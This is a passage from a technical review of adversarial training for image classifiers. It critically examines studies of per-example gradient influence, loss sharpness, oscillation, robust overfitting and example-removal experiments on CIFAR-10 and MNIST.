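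On this reading, stronger attacks spread influence over more examples. This matches the calculation for linear classifiers, in which the attack raises the weights of confident examples by the largest factor. The reading is hard to reconcile with the claim that adversarial training concentrates influence in a few examples.

However, the figures are averages over epochs, so the ratio reflects both differences between examples and differences between early and late training. Gradients in ordinary training shrink late in the run, which inflates the ratio at ε = 0. A firm conclusion would require the distribution of gradient lengths at individual epochs.

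The gradients may be longer because an adversarially trained network fits its training inputs less well, which keeps the factor 1−p′ larger. This doesn't easily explain the rise after the learning-rate cut, because the adversarial training loss normally falls then. The rise suggests instead that the margins became more sensitive to the parameters.

Part of that sensitivity may come from the scale of the weights. ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Shrinking the weights before a normalisation layer leaves the output almost unchanged but lengthens the gradient in proportion. A longer gradient therefore does not always mean that training has become less stable.

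Dabouei and colleagues argue that high variance hampers training because a known convergence bound for gradient descent with momentum grows with σ². They then built an optimiser that limits the length of each example's gradient. The convergence bound is an upper limit, though, so a larger σ² does not prove that these runs converged more slowly.

### Why input gradients and parameter gradients correlate

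Dabouei and colleagues also compared the lengths of the loss's parameter gradient, ‖∇_θL‖, and input gradient, ‖∇ₓL‖, for 1,000 training examples. The two lengths were strongly correlated in both networks. The correlation grew during training and was stronger in ordinary than in adversarial training. It is useful because a single backward pass gives the input gradients of a whole batch, whereas Dabouei and colleagues needed a separate pass for each example to measure the length of its parameter gradient.

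This may not support Cheng and colleagues' claim that examples with large input gradients dominate training, because their claim concerns the input gradient of the *logit*, and Dabouei and colleagues measured that of the *loss*. For two classes, the loss's input gradient and parameter gradient both contain the factor 1−p, so their lengths will correlate even if an example's sensitivity to its input is unrelated to its sensitivity to the parameters.

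Variation in 1−p can strongly correlate the lengths of the loss's input and parameter gradients. Suppose the lengths of the margin's input and parameter gradients vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 30% of its mean. If 1−p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation between the lengths of the two loss gradients is 0.74. If 1−p is 0.01 for 90% of the examples and 0.5 for the rest, it is 0.91.

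The second case resembles a network that has fitted most of its training set. This could explain why the correlation grew during training and was stronger in ordinary training, where the network fits more examples confidently. One could test the claim about logit gradients by dividing both lengths by 1−p and checking whether any correlation remains, but Dabouei and colleagues report the correlation only for the loss gradients.

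### Gradients that change direction between epochs

How an example's gradient changes over time matters more for oscillation than how long the gradient is, because a long gradient can still pull steadily in one direction. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, measured this change on CIFAR-10 with random labels, a deliberately hard setting in which a network can fit the training set only by memorising each image. They used a 28-layer wide ResNet and a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255.

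They compared standard PGD training with TRADES, a variant that adds two terms:

loss on the clean input + β · (largest divergence between the predictions for the clean and perturbed inputs)

The attack in TRADES tries to change the network's prediction, regardless of the label. With true labels, PGD training and TRADES both fitted almost all the training images. With random labels, PGD training failed, while a TRADES network matched the assigned labels on 99.8% of the clean and 99.6% of the attacked training images. PGD training still failed with larger networks, one-step attacks, other optimisers or a lower learning rate. It succeeded when the perturbation budget was reduced to ε = 1/255, but failed at 2/255 and above.

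Dong and colleagues looked for the cause with three measurements:

- They divided the length of the added gradient by that of the clean gradient. For TRADES, they used the gradient of the divergence term in place of the added gradient. During the first 1,000 updates, the ratio was consistently higher for PGD training.
- They shifted the parameters of an untrained network slightly in a random direction, attacked the images again and measured how far the gradients had moved. With PGD training, even small shifts changed the gradients abruptly. With TRADES and with clean training, the change was more gradual.
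- They compared the gradients for the same data in successive epochs. The cosine similarity was lower for PGD training, so the pull of the same images changed direction more.

The kinks that Liu and colleagues describe would produce abrupt changes like these, but a steep, smooth change could look the same when measured at a finite distance. All three results are averages, so they do not show whether a few images caused most of the instability.

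Poor gradient alignment between epochs could also result from failed training rather than cause it. To test their explanation, Dong and colleagues trained on a mixture of the clean and adversarial losses and gradually raised the adversarial share from 0 to 1. The network then fitted the random labels, so it had enough capacity and the obstacle was in the optimisation. However, besides changing gradient stability, the mixture lets the network memorise the clean images first.

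PGD training failed again with 80% label noise. Dong and colleagues measured the gradient lengths of 100 correctly labelled and 100 wrongly labelled training images. In ordinary training, the correctly labelled images had longer gradients at first, which helped the network learn the true classes. In PGD training, the two groups' gradients had almost the same average length. Dong and colleagues concluded that unstable gradients from the wrong labels overwhelmed the useful ones.

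Training failed here even though neither group had longer per-image gradients on average. The wrongly labelled images could outweigh the others because they were far more numerous, which is a different mechanism from dominance by a few examples. The equal lengths may also be a result of the failure, since a network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 has 1−p = 0.9 for every image, whatever its label. Equal group averages can also hide large differences within each group.

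### Uneven vulnerability

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Improved Adversarial Training Through Adaptive Instance-wise Loss Smoothing*, measured how much an attack harms each example, which is related to influence but not the same. They define an example's vulnerability as its loss after the attack minus its loss before it. They were the first to report that adversarial training reduces the overall loss while leaving a considerable proportion of the training examples worse off.

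The journal version, *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness* (Li and Spratling, 2025), reports results for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, tested with 50 steps of PGD. The standard deviation of vulnerability grew during training. Average vulnerability rose for the most vulnerable tenth of the images and fell below zero for the least vulnerable tenth, meaning the attack lowered the loss on those images.

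Li and Spratling then measured how far each training image had to move along its attack direction before the most robust version of the network changed its predicted class. About 20% of the images changed class within the perturbation budget, and around 5% did so within a third of it. About half kept their class at twice the budget. About 14% kept it at roughly thirty times the budget, beyond which the limits on pixel values prevent further change.

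Li and Spratling explain this with the gradient-penalty approximation. Adversarial training minimises a sum over all examples, so the total can fall while the input gradients of some examples grow, if the other terms shrink by more. They call this a "robust shortcut". The approximation allows this trade-off but does not predict which examples' gradients will grow.

An example's vulnerability, meaning how much an attack raises its loss, does not reliably indicate how much the example influences the parameters, because the loss can grow without limit while the loss derivative cannot exceed 1. If an attack lowers an example's confidence from 0.5 to 0.01, its loss rises by 3.9 and its derivative by 0.49. If the attack lowers another example's confidence from 0.98 to 0.5, the loss rises by only 0.67, but the derivative rises by 0.48. The first example is almost six times as vulnerable, yet the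 two derivatives rise by about the same amount. Vulnerability can therefore become much more uneven across examples without a similar change in their gradients.

This result also does not contradict the falling ratio in the data of Dabouei and colleagues. Li and Spratling compare early and late stages of adversarial training, whereas the ratio falls between training runs with different budgets. Influence could be more even under adversarial training than under ordinary training and still become less even as adversarial training continues.

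The hardest examples are largely the same from one network to another. Dong and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting points and ranked all the training images by adversarial loss. The rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, which means the networks agreed on the order of about 92% of image pairs. For two different architectures, the coefficient was 0.78, which means they agreed on 89% of pairs.

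Which training examples are most vulnerable depends on the attack. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) compares the 10,000 examples (a fifth of the training set) most vulnerable to PGD with the 10,000 most vulnerable to an attack based on the Carlini–Wagner method, which uses a different loss. The two groups did not contain the same examples, so weights chosen for one attack can emphasise the wrong examples when the network faces another.

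## Measurements of curvature and oscillation during training

Per-example gradients can show whether an example dominates the updates, but an example can dominate without making the parameters oscillate. Evidence on oscillation comes from the gradients at the start and end of training, the curvature of the loss, and changes in robust accuracy from one epoch to the next. The two most detailed sets of curvature measurements appear to contradict each other.

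### Gradients at the start and end of training

After their analysis of kinks, Liu and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They used PGD, cross-entropy and mini-batches, with budgets up to ε = 0.4 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They recorded the length of the mini-batch gradient during the first and last 500 updates on MNIST and the first and last 2,000 on CIFAR-10.

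Early in training, larger perturbation budgets produced smaller gradients. The parameters moved away from their initial values more slowly, and the robust training error took longer to fall. This may be because nearly all margins are small at this stage and, in the linear calculation, examples with margins smaller than the attack's shift pull the weights towards zero.

Small networks may never leave the starting region. If every unit in one ReLU layer outputs zero for all training images, no gradient reaches the layers before it. The layers after it always receive the same input, so the network gives the same output for every image. LeNet failed to converge on MNIST with ε = 0.4 when Liu and colleagues cut its width to a quarter or an eighth.

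At the end of training the order reversed. The gradient was almost zero after ordinary training and grew with the perturbation budget after adversarial training, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign that the parameters were still oscillating. Poorly fitted examples could also explain the larger gradients. Even at an exact minimum of the average loss, mini-batch gradients vanish only if the network has fitted every example. Otherwise the gradients of individual examples cancel over the whole training set but not within a batch. Large budgets leave more examples poorly fitted, so they would increase the final mini-batch gradients even without oscillation. Measuring the full-batch gradient at the same parameters would distinguish the two explanations.

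### Curvature at the end of training

Liu and colleagues also estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the parameter Hessian in the trained networks. Training with a larger budget produced larger eigenvalues on both datasets. Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training leads to sharper minima.

A loss with larger values could have larger eigenvalues because of its scale. To rule this out, the researchers divided the eigenvalues by the average loss at ten random parameter settings. On CIFAR-10, that average was 2.3034 without an attack and 2.3071 at ε = 8/255. Both are close to ln 10 ≈ 2.3026, the loss of a network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1. The correction therefore divides all the eigenvalues by nearly the same number and doesn't adjust for how well each network fits its training data at the end of training.

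That fit matters a great deal under cross-entropy. For two classes, an example's main contribution to the Hessian is

p(1−p) · (∇_θ z)(∇_θ z)ᵀ

The first factor is the logit curvature, which is 0.001 for an example that ordinary training brings to p = 0.999 and 0.21 for an attacked example that adversarial training leaves at p′ = 0.7. The second example contributes 210 times as much curvature, even if its logit is no more sensitive to the parameters. Liu and colleagues observed that the training loss covered a smaller range under large budgets, which suggests that those networks finished with a poorer fit.

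They also moved the trained parameters a short distance in opposite directions and attacked the training images at both points. Along a random direction, the robust error stayed the same and the two perturbations of an image were very similar. Along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the robust error rose sharply and the perturbations differed much more. Liu and colleagues take this to confirm that abrupt changes in the attack make the loss non-smooth. But a fast, smooth change in the perturbations would give the same result, and the network's input gradients probably do change quickly along that eigenvector, because its outputs change fastest there.

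### The effect of a weight change on the gradient

Cheng and colleagues used a different measure to test their Theorem 6, which links longer perturbations to higher curvature. In AlexNet and VGG-11 networks for MNIST, they updated a layer's weights W using one clean digit and recalculated that digit's gradient. They did the same with the attacked digit, whose perturbation they kept fixed. For each, they computed

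‖gradient after the update − gradient before it‖ / (D · ‖ΔW‖)

where ΔW is the weight change and D the layer's width. The division makes updates of different lengths comparable. A given amount of weight change usually altered the gradient much more for the attacked digit, and Cheng and colleagues consider the theorem verified.

The measure has a simple form if only one layer changes, no ReLU unit switches on or off, and the problem has two classes. The logit is then linear in W, the update is parallel to ∇_W z, and for small steps the measure equals

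p(1−p) · ‖∇_W z‖² / D

Apart from the factor 1/D, this is the layer's sharpness for that digit. An attack that lowers the confidence from 0.999 to 0.9 raises p(1−p) from 0.001 to 0.09, a 90-fold increase, while an attack that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces p(1−p) from 0.25 to 0.048. Since a trained network classifies most MNIST digits confidently, the test could have given the same result even if the perturbation did not grow exponentially. The increase would then come mainly from confident digits, whereas the theory attributes the oscillation to unconfident ones.

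Like the theorem, the test covers only one digit at a time. High curvature for individual digits raises the sharpness of the average loss much less if the directions of high curvature differ from digit to digit.

### Sharpness throughout training

Feng and Paudice measured sharpness along the whole course of training. They used full-batch gradient descent with a constant step size and squared error, because ordinary training shows the edge of stability most clearly under those conditions. Their main training set contained 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 250 from each of four classes. They trained four networks:

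- a fully connected network with two hidden layers (854,000 parameters)
- a convolutional network with two convolutional layers (544,000)
- a residual network with nine blocks (293,000)
- a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them through attention (661,000).

In ordinary training, sharpness rose and then oscillated around the threshold 2/η. The only exception was the fully connected network at the smallest step size, 0.005. In adversarial training, sharpness also rose at first, but then oscillated with a downward trend and ended well below 2/η.

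The pattern held for FGSM and PGD, with ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255 to 4/255 and ℓ2 budgets of 28/255 to 112/255. These budgets are smaller than the usual 8/255 and 127/255 because Feng and Paudice chose them to compare the two kinds of training, not to reach high robust accuracy. The pattern also appeared with 600 and 800 training images, and on SVHN for three of the architectures.

The measurement method could exaggerate the fall in sharpness. It recalculated the direction of highest curvature only every 100 steps and measured curvature along the old direction in between. Curvature along an outdated direction can't exceed the true sharpness, so the values between recalculations may be too low. Values measured at each recalculation don't have this error, so it is unlikely to explain a decline over thousands of steps.

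The adversarial loss and sharpness began to oscillate at about the same time, though the loss still fell over the long run. The loss kept oscillating while sharpness declined, so high curvature alone does not explain the oscillations well. Kinks in the adversarial loss could sustain them at low sharpness, although Feng and Paudice leave the general mechanism open.

Adversarial training changes its inputs at every step, which might by itself disturb the sharpness. As a control, Feng and Paudice trained the convolutional network on images with small random perturbations, drawn afresh at each step. Sharpness then behaved as in ordinary training. The control shows that changing the inputs is not enough to disturb the sharpness, but random perturbations are much weaker than adversarial ones. For a linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights, moving every pixel value by ε, up or down at random,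 typically changes the margin by only 1/55 as much as the worst-case attack. A stricter control would use perturbations that are as damaging as adversarial ones but don't respond to each update of the network.

### A model with two variables

To explain the low final sharpness, Feng and Paudice adapt a model that Ahn and colleagues used to study ordinary training. The model has two parameters, x and y, and one training example with input 0 and target 0. Its prediction for an input u is y(x + u), so the loss without an attack is ℓ(xy). Here ℓ is the Huber loss, which equals half the squared error for errors up to 1 and grows linearly beyond that.

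The attack may move the input by up to ε. It always pushes x + u further from zero, so the adversarial loss is

ℓ((|x| + ε) · |y|)

Without an attack, the loss is zero wherever x = 0 or y = 0. Training starts with y larger than x and both of order 1/√η, and x soon approaches zero. The curvature in the x direction there is y². While y² exceeds 2/η, x keeps jumping across zero. Each jump lowers y a little, until y² falls just below 2/η. Then x settles at zero, y stops changing, and the sharpness stays near 2/η.

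With an attack, x = 0 no longer gives a zero loss, because the attacked value |x| + ε is at least ε. Only y = 0 does, so the gradient keeps lowering y after y² has fallen below 2/η. The sharpness at y = 0 is (|x| + ε)². By Proposition 5.1, the limiting sharpness is of order η + ε² for a small enough step size, provided that no step lands exactly on a point where the loss has no second derivative.

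With η = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and a starting point of x = 11.25 and y = 18.75, the update rules give a final sharpness just under 200 without an attack and about 0.01 with one. During training with the attack, x repeatedly crosses the kink at zero even when the sharpness is far below 200. The two-variable model reproduces both the low sharpness and the continued oscillation. Neither can come from some examples having more influence than others, because the model is trained on only one example.

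The proposition covers only where training ends, so it doesn't explain the initial rise in sharpness. It also relies on the attack making one whole set of minima unavailable, and Feng and Paudice do not show that the same happens in their networks.

### Why the findings differ

The studies of Liu and colleagues and of Feng and Paudice differ in several ways at once:

| | Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Feng and Paudice |
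|---|---|---|
| Curvature measured | after training | throughout training |
| Loss | cross-entropy | squared error |
| Updates | mini-batches, momentum | full batch |
| Step size | 0.1, later 0.01 and 0.001 | constant |
| Largest ℓ∞ budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Attacked inputs in the Hessian | fixed | fixed |

Part of the disagreement comes from when sharpness was measured. A final value doesn't show whether sharpness rose or fell during training, so the downward trend within a run is compatible with the results of Liu and colleagues. But the results conflict late in training, when Feng and Paudice found lower sharpness with an attack than without one, while Liu and colleagues found higher sharpness.

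The choice of loss could explain this reversal. A well-fitted example still contributes curvature under squared error, but its contribution fades under cross-entropy. In ordinary training, sharpness would then end low under cross-entropy and stay near 2/η under squared error, as the two studies found. Neither study tests this explanation, because each used only one loss. Feng and Paudice varied the architecture, dataset, step size, attack and number of images, but always used squared error, while Liu and colleagues always used cross-entropy.

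Mini-batches are also untested as a cause. They add noise to the updates, and full-batch sharpness need not settle near 2/η in mini-batch training. The step size also falls during training, which raises the 2/η threshold. Leaving momentum aside, reducing η from 0.1 to 0.001 raises it from 20 to 2,000, allowing much sharper minima at the end of a run. An experiment that changed only the loss, and then only the batch size, could show which difference matters.

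Both studies hold the attacked inputs fixed, which limits both results but can't explain why they disagree. If the attack finds the worst perturbation, the adversarial loss equals the fixed-input loss at the current parameters and is at least as high everywhere else. If both losses have second derivatives there, the adversarial loss curves upwards at least as strongly. Low sharpness measured with fixed inputs therefore doesn't prove that the adversarial loss is flat.

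Differentiating through the attack would not help much for FGSM and ℓ∞ PGD. As in the linear case, the perturbation stays constant until a sign flips, and until then the full second derivative equals the one computed with the input held fixed. The Hessian misses the kinks at these sign flips, and detecting them requires comparing gradients at nearby parameters, rerunning the attack at each. An ℓ2 perturbation changes smoothly with the parameters, so the full second derivative would contain an additional term.

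### Swings in robust accuracy and parameter interpolation

Robust accuracy also oscillated when Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several adversarial methods in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*. It swung visibly between epochs early in training, and later it declined on test images while training accuracy continued to rise.

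They looked for the cause using a small artificial dataset of two concentric rings. They trained a network with one hidden layer for 50 epochs, using five-step PGD with ε = 0.1. Robust accuracy fell suddenly in some epochs, such as the 27th, when the decision boundary moved a long way and left points near it on the wrong side. They chose a learning rate of 0.5 to reproduce the difficulties seen on real images, so the experiment illustrates how a moving boundary lowers robust accuracy but doesn't explain why the boundary moves so far.

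Their remedy, parameter interpolation, pulls the parameters back at the end of each epoch:

new parameters = λ · (parameters at the start of the epoch) + (1 − λ) · (parameters at its end)

The next epoch starts from the interpolated parameters. In epoch n, λ is (n + 1)/(n + 10), so it rises from 0.18 in the first epoch to 0.93 in the 120th. If an epoch moves a parameter from 1 to −1, interpolation moves it back to 0 in epoch 8 and to 0.8 in epoch 80. The method reduces the net movement per epoch without changing the updates within it.

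In the main comparison, ordinary PGD training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached a robust accuracy of 50.3% at its best epoch and 45.9% at its last, measured with 20-step PGD. The full method reached 53.7% and 52.8%, but it also adds a penalty that compares the network's outputs on clean and attacked images and weights each example by 1−p, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of interpolation. The gap between the best and final epochs also measures robust overfitting rather than swings between neighbouring epochs.

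Separate runs without the penalty used a larger network, a wide ResNet. The table compares them with plain PGD training. AutoAttack combines several attacks, and many researchers use it as a standard test.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 86.87% | 48.77% | 47.78% |
| CIFAR-10, with interpolation | 85.56% | 52.80% | 48.35% |
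| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 59.30% | 28.13% | 23.99% |
| CIFAR-100, with interpolation | 60.09% | 34.46% | 29.47% |

Interpolation improved robust accuracy in every case, but on CIFAR-10 the gain was 4.0 points under PGD and only 0.6 under AutoAttack. It also improved TRADES by 3.4 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and MAIL, which explicitly weights vulnerable examples, by 5.0 points. Interpolation therefore seems to help whether or not the loss weights examples explicitly.

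### Changing the budget during training

Liu and colleagues instead start with a budget of zero and raise it gradually to a target, either linearly or along a cosine curve. On CIFAR-10, both of their schedules reach the target of 8/255 halfway through a training period. The cyclic version divides 200 epochs into three periods and resets the budget and learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. It saves a network at the end of each period and combines the three networks' predictions.

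Gradual budgets gave the clearest benefit on MNIST with ε = 0.4. They worked over a wider range of learning rates than a constant budget, sped up training at low rates and prevented divergence at high ones. With the cosine schedule, the error under 50-step PGD fell from 8.6% to 6.6%. The narrow LeNets that had failed under a constant budget now trained successfully.

Gradually raising the learning rate did not have the same effect as gradually raising the attack budget. Liu and colleagues increased the learning rate from zero over the first ten epochs while keeping the budget constant, and ran each setting five times. At a final rate of 0.0001, the results were worse than with a gradual budget. At 0.0003 and 0.001, training sometimes failed to converge.

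The CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 separate the effect of the budget from the effect of combining networks. Robust error is the share of test images misclassified under ten-step PGD.

| Budget | One network: clean error | Robust error | Three networks: clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 18.62% | 55.00% | 21.00% | 48.98% |
| Cosine | 18.43% | 53.95% | 19.90% | 48.57% |
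| Linear | 18.55% | 53.46% | 20.26% | 48.60% |

On CIFAR-10, the cyclic cosine schedule reduced robust error by 6.4 points compared with a single network trained at a constant budget. Resetting only the learning rate and combining three networks gave 6.0 of those points. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that changing the budget stabilises training, and the MNIST experiments are more informative.

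### What steadier training implies about the cause

Gradually increasing the attack budget changes the examples' implicit weights, although it adds no explicit weights to the loss. According to the linear calculation, weak early attacks keep the examples' relative influence more unequal, as in the schedule of Wang and colleagues, yet training becomes more reliable. This is evidence against unequal relative influence being the main cause of the early difficulties.

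The result is weaker evidence against a claim about added gradients, because a weak attack adds less to every example's pull. A smaller ε also weakens the pull towards zero weights and limits the size of the jumps at kinks. Any of these changes could explain the improvement, and the first two fit the slow escape from the starting region particularly well.

Interpolation changes neither the loss nor the attack, so at any given parameters each example's share of the batch gradient stays the same. Since interpolation dampens swings in robust accuracy without changing these shares, unequal shares need not produce large swings. But a few dominant examples could still have caused the swings, because pulling the parameters back dampens them whatever their cause. To identify the cause, researchers would have to change the influence of those examples directly and see whether the oscillations change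 too.

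## Experiments that remove or weaken selected examples

Removing an example from training stops it from influencing the parameters, so removal tests the effect of that influence more directly than measuring it does. Researchers have mostly used removal to explain two failures other than oscillation. One is robust overfitting, in which robustness declines on test data while still improving on training data. The other is catastrophic overfitting in one-step training. Either can happen while the training loss looks normal, so these experiments provide only indirect evidence about whether dominant examples make the parameters oscillate.

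### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that prolonged adversarial training can increase robust test error, whereas in ordinary training test error usually keeps falling or levels off. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD with ε = 8/255 and cut the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training loss continued to fall.

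The same pattern appeared on three other datasets, including ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The table gives the lowest robust test error reached and the error at the end of training.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget: lowest → final | ℓ2 budget: lowest → final |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% → 45.6% | 25.2% → 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% → 51.4% | 28.4% → 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% → 78.6% | 56.8% → 62.5% |
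| ImageNet | 62.7% → 85.5% | 63.0% → 94.8% |

Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the curves but did not stop the decline, and the lowest error was higher than with abrupt cuts. TRADES also overfitted, with its error rising from 44.1% to 50.6%. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which uses the network saved at the best epoch. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched the 43.4% error originally reported for TRADES. Rice and colleagues also tried weight penalties and several kinds of data augmentation, but none of these, used alone, clearly beat early stopping.

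### Training on easy or hard subsets

Some of the researchers who analysed kinks in the adversarial loss later asked which examples cause this decline. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), they average each example's loss under attack over all training epochs. An example's score is the share of the training set with a higher average loss, counting ties as half, so the hardest examples score near 0 and the easiest near 1. The hardest CIFAR-10 images include ambiguous and wrongly labelled ones, and the easiest look much alike.

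The ranking depends on the attack. Repeating the same PGD training changed an image's score by 0.09 on average, and replacing PGD with clean training changed it by 0.17. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 0.33. Liu and colleagues also report that scores changed by less than 0.04 between architectures. That comparison may have used clean inputs, because its figure for repeated ResNet-18 runs, 0.0189, matches their figure for clean training. However, Dong and colleagues found a similarly stable order for adversarial losses.

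Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on the easiest, the hardest or a random 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 1,000 from each class. They used ten-step PGD with ε = 8/255 and measured robustness on the full test set. Training on the random set led to robust overfitting, but training on the easiest set did not. With the hardest set, overfitting was more severe and PGD training failed to produce a robust network. The hardest images harmed FGSM and clean training much less, and those networks still reached non-trivial test accuracy.

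All three sets are the same size, so the number of images cannot explain the differences in their results. The content of the sets can, for reasons that have little to do with how much each image influences training. A network trained only on unusual or mislabelled images sees few typical ones, but is tested mostly on typical images. A network trained only on near-identical images may never become robust enough to lose much robustness later in training. When Liu and colleagues started with the easiest images and added harder ones, the larger sets helped only with early stopping, so hard images are useful for part of training.

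Liu and colleagues trained on the full dataset, which they divided into ten groups by difficulty. The loss on the easiest group fell first. Late in training, the loss fell fastest on the hardest groups while the robust test error rose. Liu and colleagues conclude that fitting hard examples causes the overfitting. The timing is consistent with this, but the easiest groups had little loss left to reduce by then, so the hardest groups would have improved fastest whether or not they caused the overfitting.

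### The theory behind the difficulty ranking

Liu and colleagues support their conclusion with a theorem on logistic regression under an ℓ2 budget. The two classes form normally distributed clouds centred at +rη and −rη, where η is a vector of length 1. A small r puts the clouds close together and makes the examples hard. The training set comes from clouds with one value of r, and the test set mixes several values r_k in proportions p_k. The robust test error is then

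Σ_k p_k · Φ(r_k · g − ε)

Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a, and g is the cosine of the angle between the learned weight vector and η. Training on well-separated clouds brings g closer to its maximum and lowers the error.

For example, suppose all test examples have r_k = 2, and that training on easy examples gives g = 0.9 while training on hard ones gives g = 0.6. Without an attack, the test errors are 3.6% and 11.5%, a gap of 7.9 points. An attack with ε = 0.5 raises them to 9.7% and 24.2%, a gap of 14.5 points. The gap must eventually shrink as ε increases, because both errors approach 100%, contrary to a corollary in the paper which states that the gap always grows with ε.

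The theorem doesn't explain why adversarial training overfits more than clean training. Under an ℓ2 budget, both converge to the same classifier, so g does not depend on ε. The larger gap comes entirely from attacking the test examples. The theorem also requires more than 10·n·ln n input dimensions for n training examples. For 10,000 images, that is over 900,000 dimensions, while CIFAR-10 images have 3,072.

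A second theorem covers nonlinear models and gives a lower limit for the Lipschitz constant, the most the output can change per unit of input change. Its main factor is

σ² + h² − C

where σ² measures how unpredictable the label is from the input, h is the range of outputs the attack can reach around a training example, and C is the mean squared training error. The limit rises as labels become noisier, as the budget widens h, and as the network fits its training set more closely. Difficulty therefore means label noise here, which is a narrower idea than a high average loss.

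For networks trained with ε = 8/255, Liu and colleagues estimated upper limits on the Lipschitz constant of about 145,000 with the easiest images, 936,000 with the random ones and 5.7 million with the hardest. This order agrees with the theorem, but the theorem's lower limit is far smaller than these estimates. For 10,000 images and the roughly 11 million parameters of ResNet-18, the theorem multiplies σ² + h² − C by only about 0.013, before further constants. The real Lipschitz constant lies somewhere between the lower and upper limits, so the theorem gives a possible reason for the order but little evidence about the constant's size.

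### Removing examples by their current loss

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They first trained a version of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets from 0 to 10/255. Small budgets caused no robust overfitting, and most examples ended up with a small loss. Large budgets caused overfitting, and the examples ended up with a mixture of small and large losses. To test whether the small-loss or the large-loss examples caused the overfitting, they removed examples within chosen ranges of loss at ε = 8/255.

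Removing large-loss examples before overfitting began, for instance at epoch 100, did not prevent a clear decline in robust test accuracy. Removing small-loss examples from the start of training eliminated the decline. The network had fitted some of these small-loss examples before the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, while the loss on others became small only after the cut. Removing these two subgroups separately showed that the examples whose loss became small after the cut caused most of the overfitting.

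Yu and colleagues explain that some attacks become too weak as the network grows more robust, and that training on the resulting examples does harm. But a small loss cannot be harmful in itself, because training with small perturbation budgets uses mostly small-loss examples and does not overfit. Their explanation therefore depends on a mismatch between an example's loss and the strength of the attack, and the removal tests don't vary that mismatch.

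Filtering out examples with small losses also prevents the network from fitting any training example closely, much as early stopping does. At the start of training, the loss on every image is close to 2.3, so the filter removes very little. It acts mainly later, dropping examples from a mini-batch once the network has fitted them. This alone could eliminate overfitting, even if no particular group of examples caused it.

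### Whether both accounts can be right

The two papers use the same dataset, the same budget and similar networks, but they classify and remove examples differently.

| | Ranking by average loss (2021) | Removal by current loss (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss used | average over the whole run | loss at that point in training |
| Examples removed | 40,000 of 50,000 | all within a chosen loss range |
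| Time of removal | before training | small losses from the start, large losses from about epoch 100 |
| Result without hard or large-loss examples | no overfitting | overfitting |
| Result without easy or small-loss examples | more severe overfitting | no overfitting |

An image can belong to both suspected groups, the hard examples and the small-loss examples. For example, an image with a loss of 2.0 for the first 100 epochs and 0.2 for the next 100 has an average loss of 1.1. That average may place it among the harder examples, but it counts as a small-loss example for the second half of training. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the overfitting to examples like this, whose loss becomes small only late in training. Liu and colleagues saw a similar late fall in loss in their hardest groups. Both findings are consistent with the idea that the harm comes from fitting, late in training,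 images that were difficult earlier.

The remaining conflict is that removing large-loss examples at epoch 100 did not prevent overfitting, although it should have removed many of the hard images. Moderately difficult images may be enough to cause overfitting. The experiment with gradually growing subsets also suggests this, since early stopping became necessary as harder images were added to the easiest ones.

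Training-set size is another possible reason, because removing large-loss examples leaves fewer images and networks generally overfit small training sets more. Yu and colleagues recognise that removal shrinks the training set, and they go on to raise the loss of small-loss examples instead of discarding them. The number of images in a loss range also changes during training, so, unlike the 2021 subsets, the groups they compare are not equal in size. Removing the same number of random examples at the same points in training would show how much of each result comes from size alone.

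In principle, closely fitting every attacked example, including the difficult ones, need not ruin robustness. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that large networks can reach almost zero adversarial training error and still be robust on new data, given good-quality data, well-separated classes and a suitable perturbation budget. The proof constructs such networks but does not show that gradient descent finds them.

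The current-loss experiments also fit poorly with the idea that a few examples with large gradients cause robust overfitting. In the example above, as the loss falls from 2.0 to 0.2, the probability of the true label rises from 0.14 to 0.82, and the loss derivative with respect to the true class's logit shrinks in magnitude from 0.86 to 0.18. If late fitting causes robust overfitting, it does so while these examples' individual gradients are shrinking, unless their logits become much more sensitive to the parameters. Many modest gradients in a consistent direction would be enough to cause it.

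### Catastrophic overfitting and local linearity

Catastrophic overfitting is faster than robust overfitting and has a different cause. *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that during one-step training, robust accuracy on validation images under 20-step PGD can drop to zero within a single epoch, as the average norm of the per-example parameter gradients on a fixed training batch grows very rapidly. This average does not reveal whether a few examples account for the growth, or whether the growth causes the collapse or results from it.

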